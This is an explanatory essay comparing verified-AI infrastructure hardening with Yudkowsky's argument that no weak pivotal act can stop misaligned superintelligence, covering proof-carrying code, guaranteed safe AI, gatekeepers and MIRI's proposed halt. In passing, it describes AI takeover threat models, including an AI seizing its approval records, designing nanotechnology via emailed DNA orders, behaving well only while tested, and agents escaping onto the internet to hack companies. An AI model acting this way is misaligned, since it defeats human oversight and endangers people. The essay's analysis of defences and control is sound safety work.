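# Hardening infrastructure with verified AI, and the claim that no weak pivotal act can stop misaligned superintelligence

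## What is being proposed, and what is being denied?

Hardening infrastructure with verified AI is a proposed defence against dangerous artificial intelligence. Hardening a system means changing it so that attacks fail, whoever or whatever the attacker is. Supporters would have AI rewrite critical software and supply mathematical proofs that certain attacks cannot succeed. They would add comparable protections to power grids and screen orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody could buy the parts of a pathogen. An AI that had escaped its developers, or a person misusing one, would then have fewer ways to cause harm.

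*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gave the most ambitious version of the idea, in which a DNA synthesiser, a drone or an AI chip would not run until secure hardware inside it had checked a proof that the action was safe. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) sketched how such a world might begin. Developers would train a model to write verified software, and organisations would give it their existing code and documentation and get back verified replacements. In the paper's optimistic scenario, this starts in 2025 and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. The vulnerabilities remain, but the work has begun. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, is paying for some of it through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade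 software and hardware.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, made an argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that implies hardening infrastructure cannot be enough. In the essay, which MIRI publishes in an edited version, he judges every proposal by whether it would stop another developer from building a superintelligence that destroys the world six months or a year later. He argues that an AI too limited to be dangerous cannot do anything large enough to pass this test. If he is right, verified power stations would be useful but would not change the outcome. MIRI concluded in a later statement, *The Problem*, that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development of the technology.

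### The danger and the ways out of it

Both sides fear a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, pursuing goals that people would reject. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, summarise why one might come about. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want. Even if they state a goal correctly, the AI may acquire a different one. For example, a system trained to earn people's approval might do best by seizing control of whatever records the approval. When interests conflict, the more intelligent party tends to win, as a grandmaster beats a novice at chess.

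In Yudkowsky's usual example of how software could kill people, an AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that sends back proteins, then pays or persuades someone to mix them in a beaker, which produces the first stage of a nanotechnology factory. The example explains why DNA synthesis is near the top of lists of things to harden. He offers it only as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could devise, so defenders could face more capable attacks than this one.

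The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe with AI and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI (2017) argued, in the strategic notes to a fundraising appeal, that humanity would need a stable period in which to think before it could reach a good long-run future. Reaching that stable period would require ending the acute risk, which would in turn require some powerful technology. MIRI expected general-purpose AI to arrive before any other technology that could end the risk, so it proposed using a deliberately minimal AI, aligned with its operators' intentions, to develop the technology needed. Yudkowsky thinks there would be little time to do this, because he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

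A pivotal act is one large action that prevents anyone from later destroying the world with a misaligned AI. Yudkowsky's stock example is burning every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train AI. He does not recommend this, but uses it to indicate how much power a pivotal act takes. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a website explaining AI alignment, defines the term more widely, as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, but applies the definition strictly. An action that raised the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. The entry also excludes curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, because neither solves the problem of aligning AI. This strictness matters for hardening because it is much harder to show that a more secure grid would be decisive for human survival than to describe it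 as relevant.

A passively safe AI is safe because it lacks the capability to do great harm. Yudkowsky describes a sponge as very passively safe. He compares an AI strong enough for a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while actively maintained design properties keep it from melting down. He says there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning pivotal acts done with an AI too limited to be dangerous even if it is misaligned.

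Some people who accept the need for a large change dislike the idea of a single actor imposing it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch instead proposes a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions bring the change about through many acts. This requires more coordination but may involve less extreme risk-taking. Hardening may be more naturally described as a pivotal process than as a single pivotal act, because many utilities, software vendors and laboratories would have to take part.

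How far hardening can go depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to prevent the attack. Attackers have long had the advantage in software because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. AI makes flaws easier for both to find. Proof could shift the balance towards defenders because, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, it eliminates entire classes of vulnerability, whereas a patch repairs a single instance. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, calls the wider programme of speeding up technologies that favour defence "defensive acceleration", or d/acc.

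### What a proof establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, with a program checking the proof. The specification states exactly what the system must or must not do.

A buffer is a stretch of computer memory reserved for some data. If it has *n* slots, programmers number them from 0 to *n* − 1. A program that reads slot *n* gets whatever happens to lie next in memory, which may be part of a password or an encryption key, and attackers look for ways to provoke such reads. The following function adds up the numbers in a buffer:

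```
function sum(buffer, n):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        total = total + buffer[i]
        i = i + 1
    return total
```

The specification might be that, for a buffer with any number of slots *n* ≥ 0 and any contents, every read of `buffer[i]` satisfies 0 ≤ *i* < *n*. This means the function never reads outside its buffer.

The proof rests on the claim that 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* whenever the program reaches the `while` line. The claim holds on the first arrival, because *i* is 0 and *n* is not negative. Now suppose it holds on some arrival and the loop continues. Then 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, so the next read falls inside the buffer. The program then adds 1 to *i*. Since *i* was a whole number below *n*, the new value is at most *n*, and the claim holds on the next arrival too. By induction, every read is in bounds, whatever the size of the buffer.

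If the programmer had typed `i <= n` instead, the check would establish only that *i* is at most *n*. The step "so the read falls inside the buffer" would not follow, and the proof would break exactly where the program reads one slot too many. Ordinary tests could miss this, because the extra slot often holds a harmless zero. Kleppmann (2025) emphasises in *Prediction* that a proof covers even the odd cases that nobody thought to test.

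People have long written arguments of this kind on paper, but an automatic checker makes the method usable against a clever adversary. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the checker confirms that it does. Finding a proof can be very hard, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath system that has 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Because the checker tests the proof itself, it doesn't matter who found it or why. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an untrusted AI write both the program and the proof, as long as it does not write the checker, and they want people to stay in charge of the specification.

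The proof about `sum` does not establish that the total is right, since a function that returned 0 without reading anything would meet the same specification. It assumes that the caller supplied the true length of the buffer, which someone must prove separately, and that the compiler and the chip carry out the instructions as written. It also does not cover side channels, which are leaks through physical effects such as timing. For example, an eavesdropper who measures how long the loop takes can estimate *n*.

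In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, says that a proof closes the gap between the specification and the program but not the gap between the specification and the world. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, and they are probably right about the computer itself. But if an employee gives a password to a fraudster over the phone, the fraudster has valid credentials, and a system that meets the specification would still let the fraudster in.

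To extend a guarantee beyond the program, the verifier needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the surroundings where the guarantee is supposed to hold. The model can be a sound overapproximation, which allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more, so anything proved safe in the model is also safe in reality. The buffer proof does this on a small scale by allowing the buffer to have any contents, although real callers supply only a few kinds of data. Doing the same for a transmission line or a virus is far harder, because the modeller has to know what is physically possible.

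### Two meanings of "verified AI"

The phrase "verified AI" covers two undertakings. In one, the guarantee covers the AI's behaviour. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defined the goal as AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against mathematical requirements. The most direct approach would be a proof about the neural network itself, but Dougherty considers that unworkable. In the attempt he regards as the last real chance, which used toy networks on a toy problem, the computation required for the proofs grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width multiplied it by nearly eight.

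The more practical version checks the AI's output. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of designs called guaranteed safe AI, which includes systems that use an AI's output only if a verifier shows, relative to a world model, that it meets a safety specification. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) called the component that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits a "gatekeeper" and gave balancing electricity grids as a possible use.

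In the other undertaking, the AI builds software or hardware, and the guarantee applies to what it builds. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person using consumer AI products took five weeks to build a stack running from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, with stated grades of verification at each layer. Earlier verified stacks had taken expert teams years.

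AI as a builder and AI under a proof check overlap, since a builder whose code is accepted only when its proof checks is itself under a proof check. They differ in which AIs they protect against. A gatekeeper restrains the AI behind it, and a rival developer can leave it out. A verified operating system resists attack by any AI, including one whose developers never agreed to use a gatekeeper. ARIA has moved from the gatekeeper towards the builder partly for this reason. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann explains that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The case for hardening rests mainly on AI as a builder. AI under a proof check is relevant when an AI controls a system such as a power grid, or when someone wants assurance about the builder.

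### Where the two sides part

Supporters of hardening and those who think it cannot be enough disagree on three questions. One is whether people can harden the systems that matter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts ordinary software, whose correctness is relative to a fixed and known machine model, with robots and other embodied AI systems, which act in surroundings that their designers know only in part. In the discussion below Goldhaber and Omohundro's article, a commenter with a background in cryptography recalled that the field took decades to define much simpler security properties. Another offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would produce the provably unpickable mechanical lock that the article suggests as a project.

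Supporters of hardening often promise less than Yudkowsky's test demands. Goldhaber and Omohundro expect a larger formally safe zone to make AI takeover more difficult, and Dougherty expects it to slow takeover down. Neither effect amounts to preventing takeover, though how much difficulty or delay would be enough is disputed.

The final question is how dangerous the AI that does the hardening would be. An AI that can repair the world's software may be equally able to break into it, since a failed proof can point straight to a flaw, as it did with the mistyped loop. Dougherty is betting that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes able to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky doubts that AI would gain such a useful ability without also gaining the dangerous ones.

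Yudkowsky's claim fails only if the same AI is too limited to threaten anyone and able to build verified infrastructure that would hold off a superintelligence. If only a dangerous AI could build such infrastructure, hardening is a pivotal act but not a weak one. If a harmless AI could build the defences but a later superintelligence could get around them, hardening may still save lives, but Yudkowsky's claim stands.

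## Why is there said to be no weak pivotal act?

Yudkowsky makes the argument in points 4 to 9 and point 11 of *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. The points overlap, but they progress from the spread of AI capability to the need for a dangerous AI.

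He thinks aligning such an AI is possible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also sets a low standard of safety, and would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects developers to miss even this standard, and argues that they have no easier task to choose instead.

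### From many developers to one strong act

GPUs are widely available, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. Developers with less computing power can therefore later build what the leading developer can build this year. Yudkowsky gives no calculation for his estimate that five others will catch up within two years, but a December 2025 analysis by MIRI's governance team, "Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year", suggests that catching up may be fast. At a rate of 60× per year, a developer could match last year's capabilities with a sixtieth of the computation. A model that takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ next year and 2.8 × 10²² the year after.

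Yudkowsky argues that an agreement among the largest developers to hold back would only delay the date when someone else builds the dangerous system, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. In 2022 he saw little sign of even such an agreement, because some of the large laboratories were run by people who openly scorned talk of AGI safety. He named Facebook AI Research, which the essay uses throughout as its example of the rival that destroys the world six months later.

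A careful developer that instead builds only a modest system faces what Yudkowsky calls the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. People often ask him why developers don't use AI only for some harmless-sounding task. Sometimes he answers that the task would take powerful and dangerous cognition, but more often that doing it would leave the rival free to carry on. He concludes that the leading developer, while it has few or no competitors, has to use its AI for one very large task that stops everyone else.

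He then argues that an AI capable of such a task would be dangerous, because the methods that best solve the problems people want solved also solve problems they would rather leave unsolved. Similarly, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Some recent evidence supports this. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in a post marking the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe Anthropic as having "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation state in its model Mythos. By the same reasoning, an AI that could design machines to destroy chips could also design machines that kill people, and its builders would be relying on it not to do so.

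Developers would also have trouble training an AI to perform a pivotal act such as destroying the world's GPUs. They can safely train an AI on tasks that it can attempt millions of times and where failure does little harm. They couldn't let it fail repeatedly at this one, if only because people would notice. They would have to train it on harmless tasks and hope that both its skill and its good behaviour carried over to a task it had never tried.

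Writing proofs is a difficult case for this part of the argument, because a proof checker grades each attempt automatically and a failed proof harms nobody, so developers can safely run millions of attempts. The task is also much the same in training as in use. In point 11, Yudkowsky denies only that anyone could both train an ability this way and save the world with it, so the dispute over proof-writing is about how much proofs can achieve.

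### Burning GPUs as a unit of measurement

Yudkowsky describes burning all GPUs as a "mild overestimate" of the power that a pivotal act requires. If it were the least demanding pivotal act available, he would have to recommend it. He thinks it would be a poor choice in practice because the nanomachines would have to find every chip in a complicated open environment, which would make the AI controlling them needlessly hard to align.

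He also says that all the pivotal acts he knows of lie outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose without being dismissed. This is why he chose an example he could disown. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he added that he wanted to be frank about how frightening such acts are, since vague plans tend to sound less frightening than they should. He also uses the example as a quick test for alignment research, asking how a proposed method would align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He finds that many proposals fail this test.

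The example of burning all the world's GPUs underestimates what a pivotal act takes, because people could manufacture new ones. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a later forum post, objects that anyone who sabotaged the GPUs would have to suppress humanity forever to keep it from building more. But the example also overestimates the difficulty by assuming that everyone who owns a GPU will resist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed international agreement points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, on machines that only ASML produces. If the governments concerned wanted to control the supply, they could do much of it with inspectors and without nanotechnology.

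The word "weak" describes the AI, not how mild the act is. Bombing a data centre is violent but requires no AI, while an AI that could peacefully persuade every government on Earth to change course within a month would be extremely dangerous.

### Three conditions that no act is said to meet

In point 7 Yudkowsky says that nobody has named a weak pivotal act because none exists. Such an act would have to meet three conditions:

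- **Safety.** The AI that performs the act is passively safe.
- **Sufficiency.** The act prevents every later AI from destroying the world.
- **Need for AI.** People cannot simply perform the act now, without waiting for AI.

If *P*(*x*), *S*(*x*) and *N*(*x*) mean that an act *x* meets the conditions of safety, sufficiency and need for AI, the claim is

¬∃*x* [ *P*(*x*) ∧ *S*(*x*) ∧ *N*(*x*) ].

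In words, there is no act that meets all three. Any two of them are easy to satisfy together, at least on the view that Yudkowsky and MIRI take of the following cases:

| Act | Safety | Sufficiency | Need for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | Yes | No | Yes |
| Having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Burning all GPUs with nanomachines | No | Yes, if nobody rebuilds them | Yes |
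| A worldwide halt enforced by governments | Yes, since no AI performs it | Yes, while it holds | No |

The Twitter example comes from Yudkowsky. He thinks that improving public debate this way would be "cool", but that Facebook AI Research would destroy the world anyway.

The need for AI is an odd condition, because an act that people could perform today would be even better than one that had to wait. Yudkowsky includes it to explain why people place their hopes in a future AI. He says they have no sufficient act available now because rival developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are. They therefore look to an AI that can do things they could not work out for themselves, and he regards that ability as what makes such an AI dangerous.

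His explanation leaves out that people often need machines for work they know how to do, because there is too much of it. This is partly true of verified software. Experts know how to write it and have written some, but there are too few of them to rewrite everything. An AI could meet this need by supplying labour of a kind people already understand, without being able to outthink anyone. Yudkowsky's remark about red and blue cars is a reason to doubt that such an AI would stay harmless.

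### How someone could deny the claim

The most direct way to refute the claim is to name an act that meets all three conditions, and people have tried. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, a list of posts on the forum where much of this debate takes place, includes one post on pivotal acts by AIs that do only mathematics and another on whether creating bacteria that decompose metal would qualify. The bacteria fail the safety condition, because an AI able to design a self-spreading organism that eats computers could presumably design one that attacks people. The forum post that objects to sabotaging GPUs proposes a "gentle foom" instead, in which a superintelligence demonstrates its power, explains the danger and switches itself off, leaving humanity to choose regulation. This is less oppressive than burning chips, but nobody could trust the superintelligence to stop unless it were already aligned,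 so the act is not weak.

Many acts might together be enough even if none is sufficient alone. The formula above does not exclude this if *x* ranges over single acts. One early critic of pivotal acts pointed to nuclear power stations, which engineers make safe with layers of protection that keep one failure from leading to the next. A heroic intervention might occasionally save a station, but most of its safety comes from elsewhere. Defenders of Yudkowsky's approach answered that many helpful-sounding plans would still leave humanity inside the acute risk period if all of them succeeded together. They are right that combining measures does not guarantee success, but Yudkowsky rejects proposals one at a time and gives no argument that a combination must be insufficient. Critch prefers a pivotal process spread over many institutions but still believes point 7 is correct, which is consistent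 if the claim is about single acts.

The remaining way is to find something sufficient that people could already do but haven't. Such an act would not strictly refute point 7, since it would not need AI, but it would mean that people need not rely on a dangerous AI. Early readers of the essay proposed talking to the leaders of the top laboratories and making them offers before concluding that nanobots were the answer. Others replied that there were too many actors, that the benefits of AI gave each of them a reason to cheat, and that nobody knew how to verify compliance.

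Whether "we can't do it now" is true depends largely on who is supposed to act. A single laboratory in 2022 could not have halted AI development around the world, but the governments of the United States and China together might have been able to.

### A deduction or an unmet challenge?

Yudkowsky supports his claim that there is no weak pivotal act by reporting that people have looked for one and found none. He also argues that stopping all other AGIs takes a lot of power, and that nothing that powerful is weak enough to be safe. If both premises of this second argument were true, the claim would follow.

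However, the premises use "power" in two senses, since an act must have a large effect on the world to stop every other AI, while an AI must be highly capable to be dangerous. Large effects do not always come from highly capable minds. A short order from a president can mobilise an army. An AI of modest ability might contribute one missing piece, such as a reliable way to verify what chips are doing, and governments could supply the force. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects anonymous views on Yudkowsky's list from eight researchers at the AI company DeepMind. One rejected point 7 on similar grounds, thinking the problem might have technical or engineering solutions that did not involve "high general-purpose agency", or that required no AI at all.

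The argument can also be stated with two thresholds, where *d* is the level of capability at which a misaligned AI could destroy the world and *u* is the level at which an AI becomes useful enough to prevent that. Weak pivotal acts exist if *u* is below *d*, and Yudkowsky claims it never is. One early reader defended him by saying that an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment can do nothing that a committed group of people could not do without it. This does not settle the matter, because capability is not a single quantity. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins, for example, do something people could not do and are not dangerous by themselves. Yudkowsky can answer that narrow programs have not ended the acute risk period, and that abilities tend to arrive together in more general systems. Both points describe how AI has developed so far, and a new kind of system could break the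 pattern.

Other readers objected early on that such a broad negative claim is hard to prove. One person who agreed still found a further argument suggestive. Rival laboratories have plans and large resources to defend them. An AI that could disrupt all those plans could also disrupt its own developer's plans and take control of the developer's data centre. This is a good argument about acts that defeat rivals against their will, but it has less force against acts that rivals accept or that leave them alone.

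In four years of discussion, nobody has proposed a weak pivotal act that Yudkowsky accepts. This is decent evidence that no weak pivotal act is obvious, but poor evidence that none exists. Few people are searching, and anyone who thought of an act outside the Overton window would have a reason not to publish it. Critics could also doubt an act that would work, because nobody can show that it would stop every later AI until those AIs arrive.

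The DeepMind researchers were similarly divided. Their summary lists point 7 among the most controversial in the team. Three of the four comments on it express conditional agreement. One agrees if a pivotal act means a "discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action", and another adds caveats about cooperation. The team disagreed more strongly with point 6, the claim that a pivotal act is necessary. They thought someone had to end the acute risk period, but not that a small group had to do it through a single unilateral act. One commenter wrote that human cooperation, or people helped by narrow AI, could end the period without any AI having dangerous capabilities.

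### From "destroying the world" to "coming into existence"

The fourth comment on point 7 agrees with Yudkowsky if a pivotal act must prevent any other AGI from coming into existence. His own wording shifts on this requirement. At the start of point 7, a weak pivotal act has to prevent any other AGI from "destroying the world a year later". A few sentences later, he explains that there is no such act because it takes a lot of power to prevent any other AGI from "coming into existence", and nothing that can do that is passively safe. He then returns to destruction and to burning GPUs.

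Keeping an AI from existing requires stopping every developer who might build it, while keeping it from destroying the world requires only that it fail to do so. Hardening pursues only the second aim. A verified operating system does not stop a rival from training a superintelligence, but supporters hope it will leave the superintelligence less to break into. Yudkowsky's premise about power therefore does not apply to hardening without a further premise, that the only way to stop such an AI from destroying the world is to stop it from existing.

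The shift also changes who opposes the act. Yudkowsky says that a pivotal act takes great power because other developers do not want to be stopped. Hardening a power grid does not require overcoming any AI developer, and most utilities would welcome the protection. Hardening would therefore be easier to carry out than a forced shutdown, but much harder to make sufficient, because the defences would later have to hold against the superintelligence itself.

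There are still good reasons to accept the further premise. In point 2 of the same essay, Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable AI with any reasonable channel to the outside world would easily gain powers that didn't depend on human infrastructure. If he is right, a defender has to anticipate every route to such powers, such as ordering DNA by email, while someone trying to prevent the AI from being built mainly has to watch for large collections of chips. Later AIs would also be stronger, so defences that worked at first might fail within a few years.

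The risk grows with the number of attempts. If 100 misaligned AIs each have an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through the defences, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that a breakout by a superintelligence anywhere "cannot be allowed to happen even once". The draft therefore aims to prevent the threat from existing at all.

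The assumption that each attack has an independent chance of success is questionable for verified systems. If a proof really excludes a kind of attack, that attack will fail however often it is tried, and the remaining risk comes from whatever the proof does not cover. Bans can also fail repeatedly. According to the annotations to the draft treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept down the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the weapons anyway. If a single failure is fatal, a ban with four exceptions would also be inadequate.

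The draft treaty also defines superintelligence in a way that makes the shift look smaller than it is. It counts any AI as superintelligent if it is capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". By this definition, any superintelligence could destroy the world, so the only safe course is to prevent one from existing. But whether an AI could succeed depends partly on the defenses it faces. If hardening worked, an AI that would count as superintelligent today might not count as one in a hardened world. The definition leaves open how far the threshold *d* can rise.

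Yudkowsky's shift seems reasonable for an AI immensely more capable than people, because no one can list what such an AI could do. It is less reasonable for the AIs that come before it. One of the DeepMind researchers remarked that point 2 depends heavily on the words "sufficiently high". In their anniversary post, Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet in 2026 and hacked other companies. Those agents did not destroy the world. When AIs at that level of capability escape, defences can still affect what happens next.

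### What Yudkowsky and MIRI recommend now

In 2022 the argument led to the conclusion that someone had to align an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act. MIRI no longer recommends trying this. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI explained that it had long placed more hope in solutions that used aligned AI than in an international agreement, because the difficulties of an agreement were so obvious. It changed its mind because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and because the public and policymakers had responded to warnings about extinction better than it expected. It still thought policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but rated every other plan it knew of lower.

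Yudkowsky had already called for a halt in 2023. In his *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he proposed shutting down all large GPU clusters and training runs, with a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. He said he might make one exception, for AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where they start talking or planning, but he would drop the exception if it complicated matters. So he accepts that a narrow AI could be useful and reasonably safe, but he does not think it could replace the halt.

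MIRI's governance team has since proposed an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Owners of clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move them into monitored facilities. States could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with narrowly targeted cyber or military operations. If governments will not agree to a halt yet, MIRI recommends that they build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later.

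This design still reflects the worry in point 4 about spreading capability. If catch-up progress really ran at 60-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than the prohibited number within two years. The agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, and lets the monitoring body lower the thresholds. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped, and MIRI now proposes to stop both.

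A halt of this kind is a pivotal act that people could perform without AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but say the political will does not exist. The halt is consistent with point 7 because it does not need AI, but it changes how the point is used. In 2022 the point was a reason to build a strong aligned AI, whereas in MIRI's current programme it is a reason not to count on a weak AI as a substitute for the halt. After a halt, Yudkowsky and Soares would have humanity enhance human intelligence first, then leave the problem of aligning a superintelligence to the smarter people who resulted.

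MIRI still sees a role for hardening. Its summary says the agreement would give people time to strengthen global coordination, make critical infrastructure more resilient and research the safe design of superhuman minds. The halt would limit how AI could help with this. A new proof-writing model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as about 30 models had been by 2025, would be illegal unless the monitoring body authorised it as a specialised run, for instance for narrow safety purposes. MIRI faces the same shortage of political will that led ARIA to turn to hardening, but concludes that people should work on creating that will.

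## How is verified AI supposed to harden infrastructure?

Tegmark and Omohundro expect hostile AIs to exist whatever the leading laboratories do, because anyone can download an open-source model and retrain it to do harm. They argue that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. Many such actions require a machine, such as a DNA synthesiser, a drone or a missile launcher. They propose rebuilding these machines so that no one, however clever, can make them do something forbidden.

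The plan's proponents illustrate it with terrorists who use an AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under the plan, biochemical design software would output only designs that it could prove safe for people. Data centres would run only certified AI programs, and factories would build the certification check into the chips. The laboratory's synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety before they operated. The terrorists would have to get past all of these barriers.

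The plan has three main components:

- **Proof-carrying code** is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. The computer that receives the program checks the proof first, so its owner need not trust the sender. George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis, for modest properties such as never confusing one type of data with another.
- **Provable contracts** are rules that secure hardware checks before a device acts. They generalise the "smart contracts" on blockchains, which are programs that make a payment once certain conditions hold. Further contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by fixing a voting procedure.
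- **Provably compliant hardware** is any device that operates only under such a contract. A compliant chip could no more run a forbidden program than an engineer could build a perpetual motion machine.

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce the rules partly because an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who enforce them now. People have also been careless. For 15 years, the code meant to prevent unauthorised launches of American nuclear missiles was 00000000.

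Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Controlling the chips would let people limit how fast frontier AI advances. This goes well beyond hardening. If every powerful chip rejected uncertified programs, AI development would be restricted about as tightly as under MIRI's proposed halt. Unlike verified software for a water company, the chip controls would also need political agreement similar to what the halt would need, because Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard that binds every provider of powerful hardware.

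Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most powerful proof-carrying programs will not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. A network would first learn the task. Then either the network would write what it had learned as ordinary code, or another AI would extract that code by studying the network's internals, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They concede that a network able to write out its own knowledge this well might already have human-level intelligence, which some researchers would consider too late. Hardening mostly avoids this problem because operating systems and firewalls are already ordinary code.

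### Why only impossibility would be enough

However intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that nothing short of a proof will stop a superintelligence. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that, since computers have a finite number of states, if no proof exists that a computer is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

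For a finite machine, the conclusion follows even without Gödel's theorem. Someone could list every state the machine can reach and check whether any is unsafe. If none were, the list would be the proof. But a machine with just 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. There may therefore be a proof that no one can write down, or a flaw that no attacker can find, so the theorem does not show that every system without a known proof will be successfully attacked.

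Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument for proving that infrastructure is safe. They accept that it could be safe without a proof, but its owners would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. A proof that anyone can check is much harder to fake.

Most real defences also cannot make a breach strictly impossible. An attacker has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of guessing a 256-bit key on the first attempt, so the statement "nobody can get in without being given the key" is false and cannot be proved. Cryptographers instead prove that an attacker's chance of success is negligible, usually assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. Physical devices are weaker still. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an adversary who uses enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, so they want devices that detect tampering and erase their keys. They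 also call for research into proofs that the probability of a bad outcome is below a specified limit.

### World model, specification and verifier

Probabilities of this kind are central to guaranteed safe AI, a family of designs that Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and 14 others defined in a joint paper. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. An AI might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

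To see how the parts of the framework fit together, suppose an AI operates the gates that release water from a reservoir. If no gate opens when it should, the reservoir floods the valley.

The engineers start with a world model. They know that a gate sometimes sticks, but they can only say that the chance in any given hour is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. They have no good reason to prefer one value in that range, so they keep a set of models, one for each value. Economists call uncertainty about the odds themselves Knightian uncertainty.

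Next comes the safety specification. It might say that the chance of a flood within a year must be at most 1 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues think that such limits should ideally come from collective deliberation, since they express how much risk a society will accept. If 𝓜 is the set of models, *T* the period covered and ε the permitted risk, the guarantee has the form

for every *M* in 𝓜, *P*<sub>*M*</sub>(the system reaches an unsafe state within time *T*) ≤ ε.

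The AI then proposes a way of operating the gates, and the verifier must establish that the proposal satisfies the inequality. If the AI uses only one gate, then under the worst model the chance that it sticks at some point in the year's 8,760 hours is 1 − 0.999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 99.98 per cent, so the verifier rejects the plan. Now suppose the AI opens a second gate whenever the first one sticks, and the gates fail independently. The probability that both stick in the same hour is at most one in a million, so the risk over the year is at most 8,760 in a million, or 0.876 per cent, and the plan passes.

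But if the two gates share a power supply, they may fail together, and the true risk could be almost as high as with one gate. The proof would still be valid for the model, but the model wouldn't match the real system. A sound overapproximation would include models in which both gates fail at once, so the verifier would reject the second plan too. Cautious models can therefore rule out plans that would have worked. One of the main disputes about the approach is whether anyone can write adequate world models for real infrastructure.

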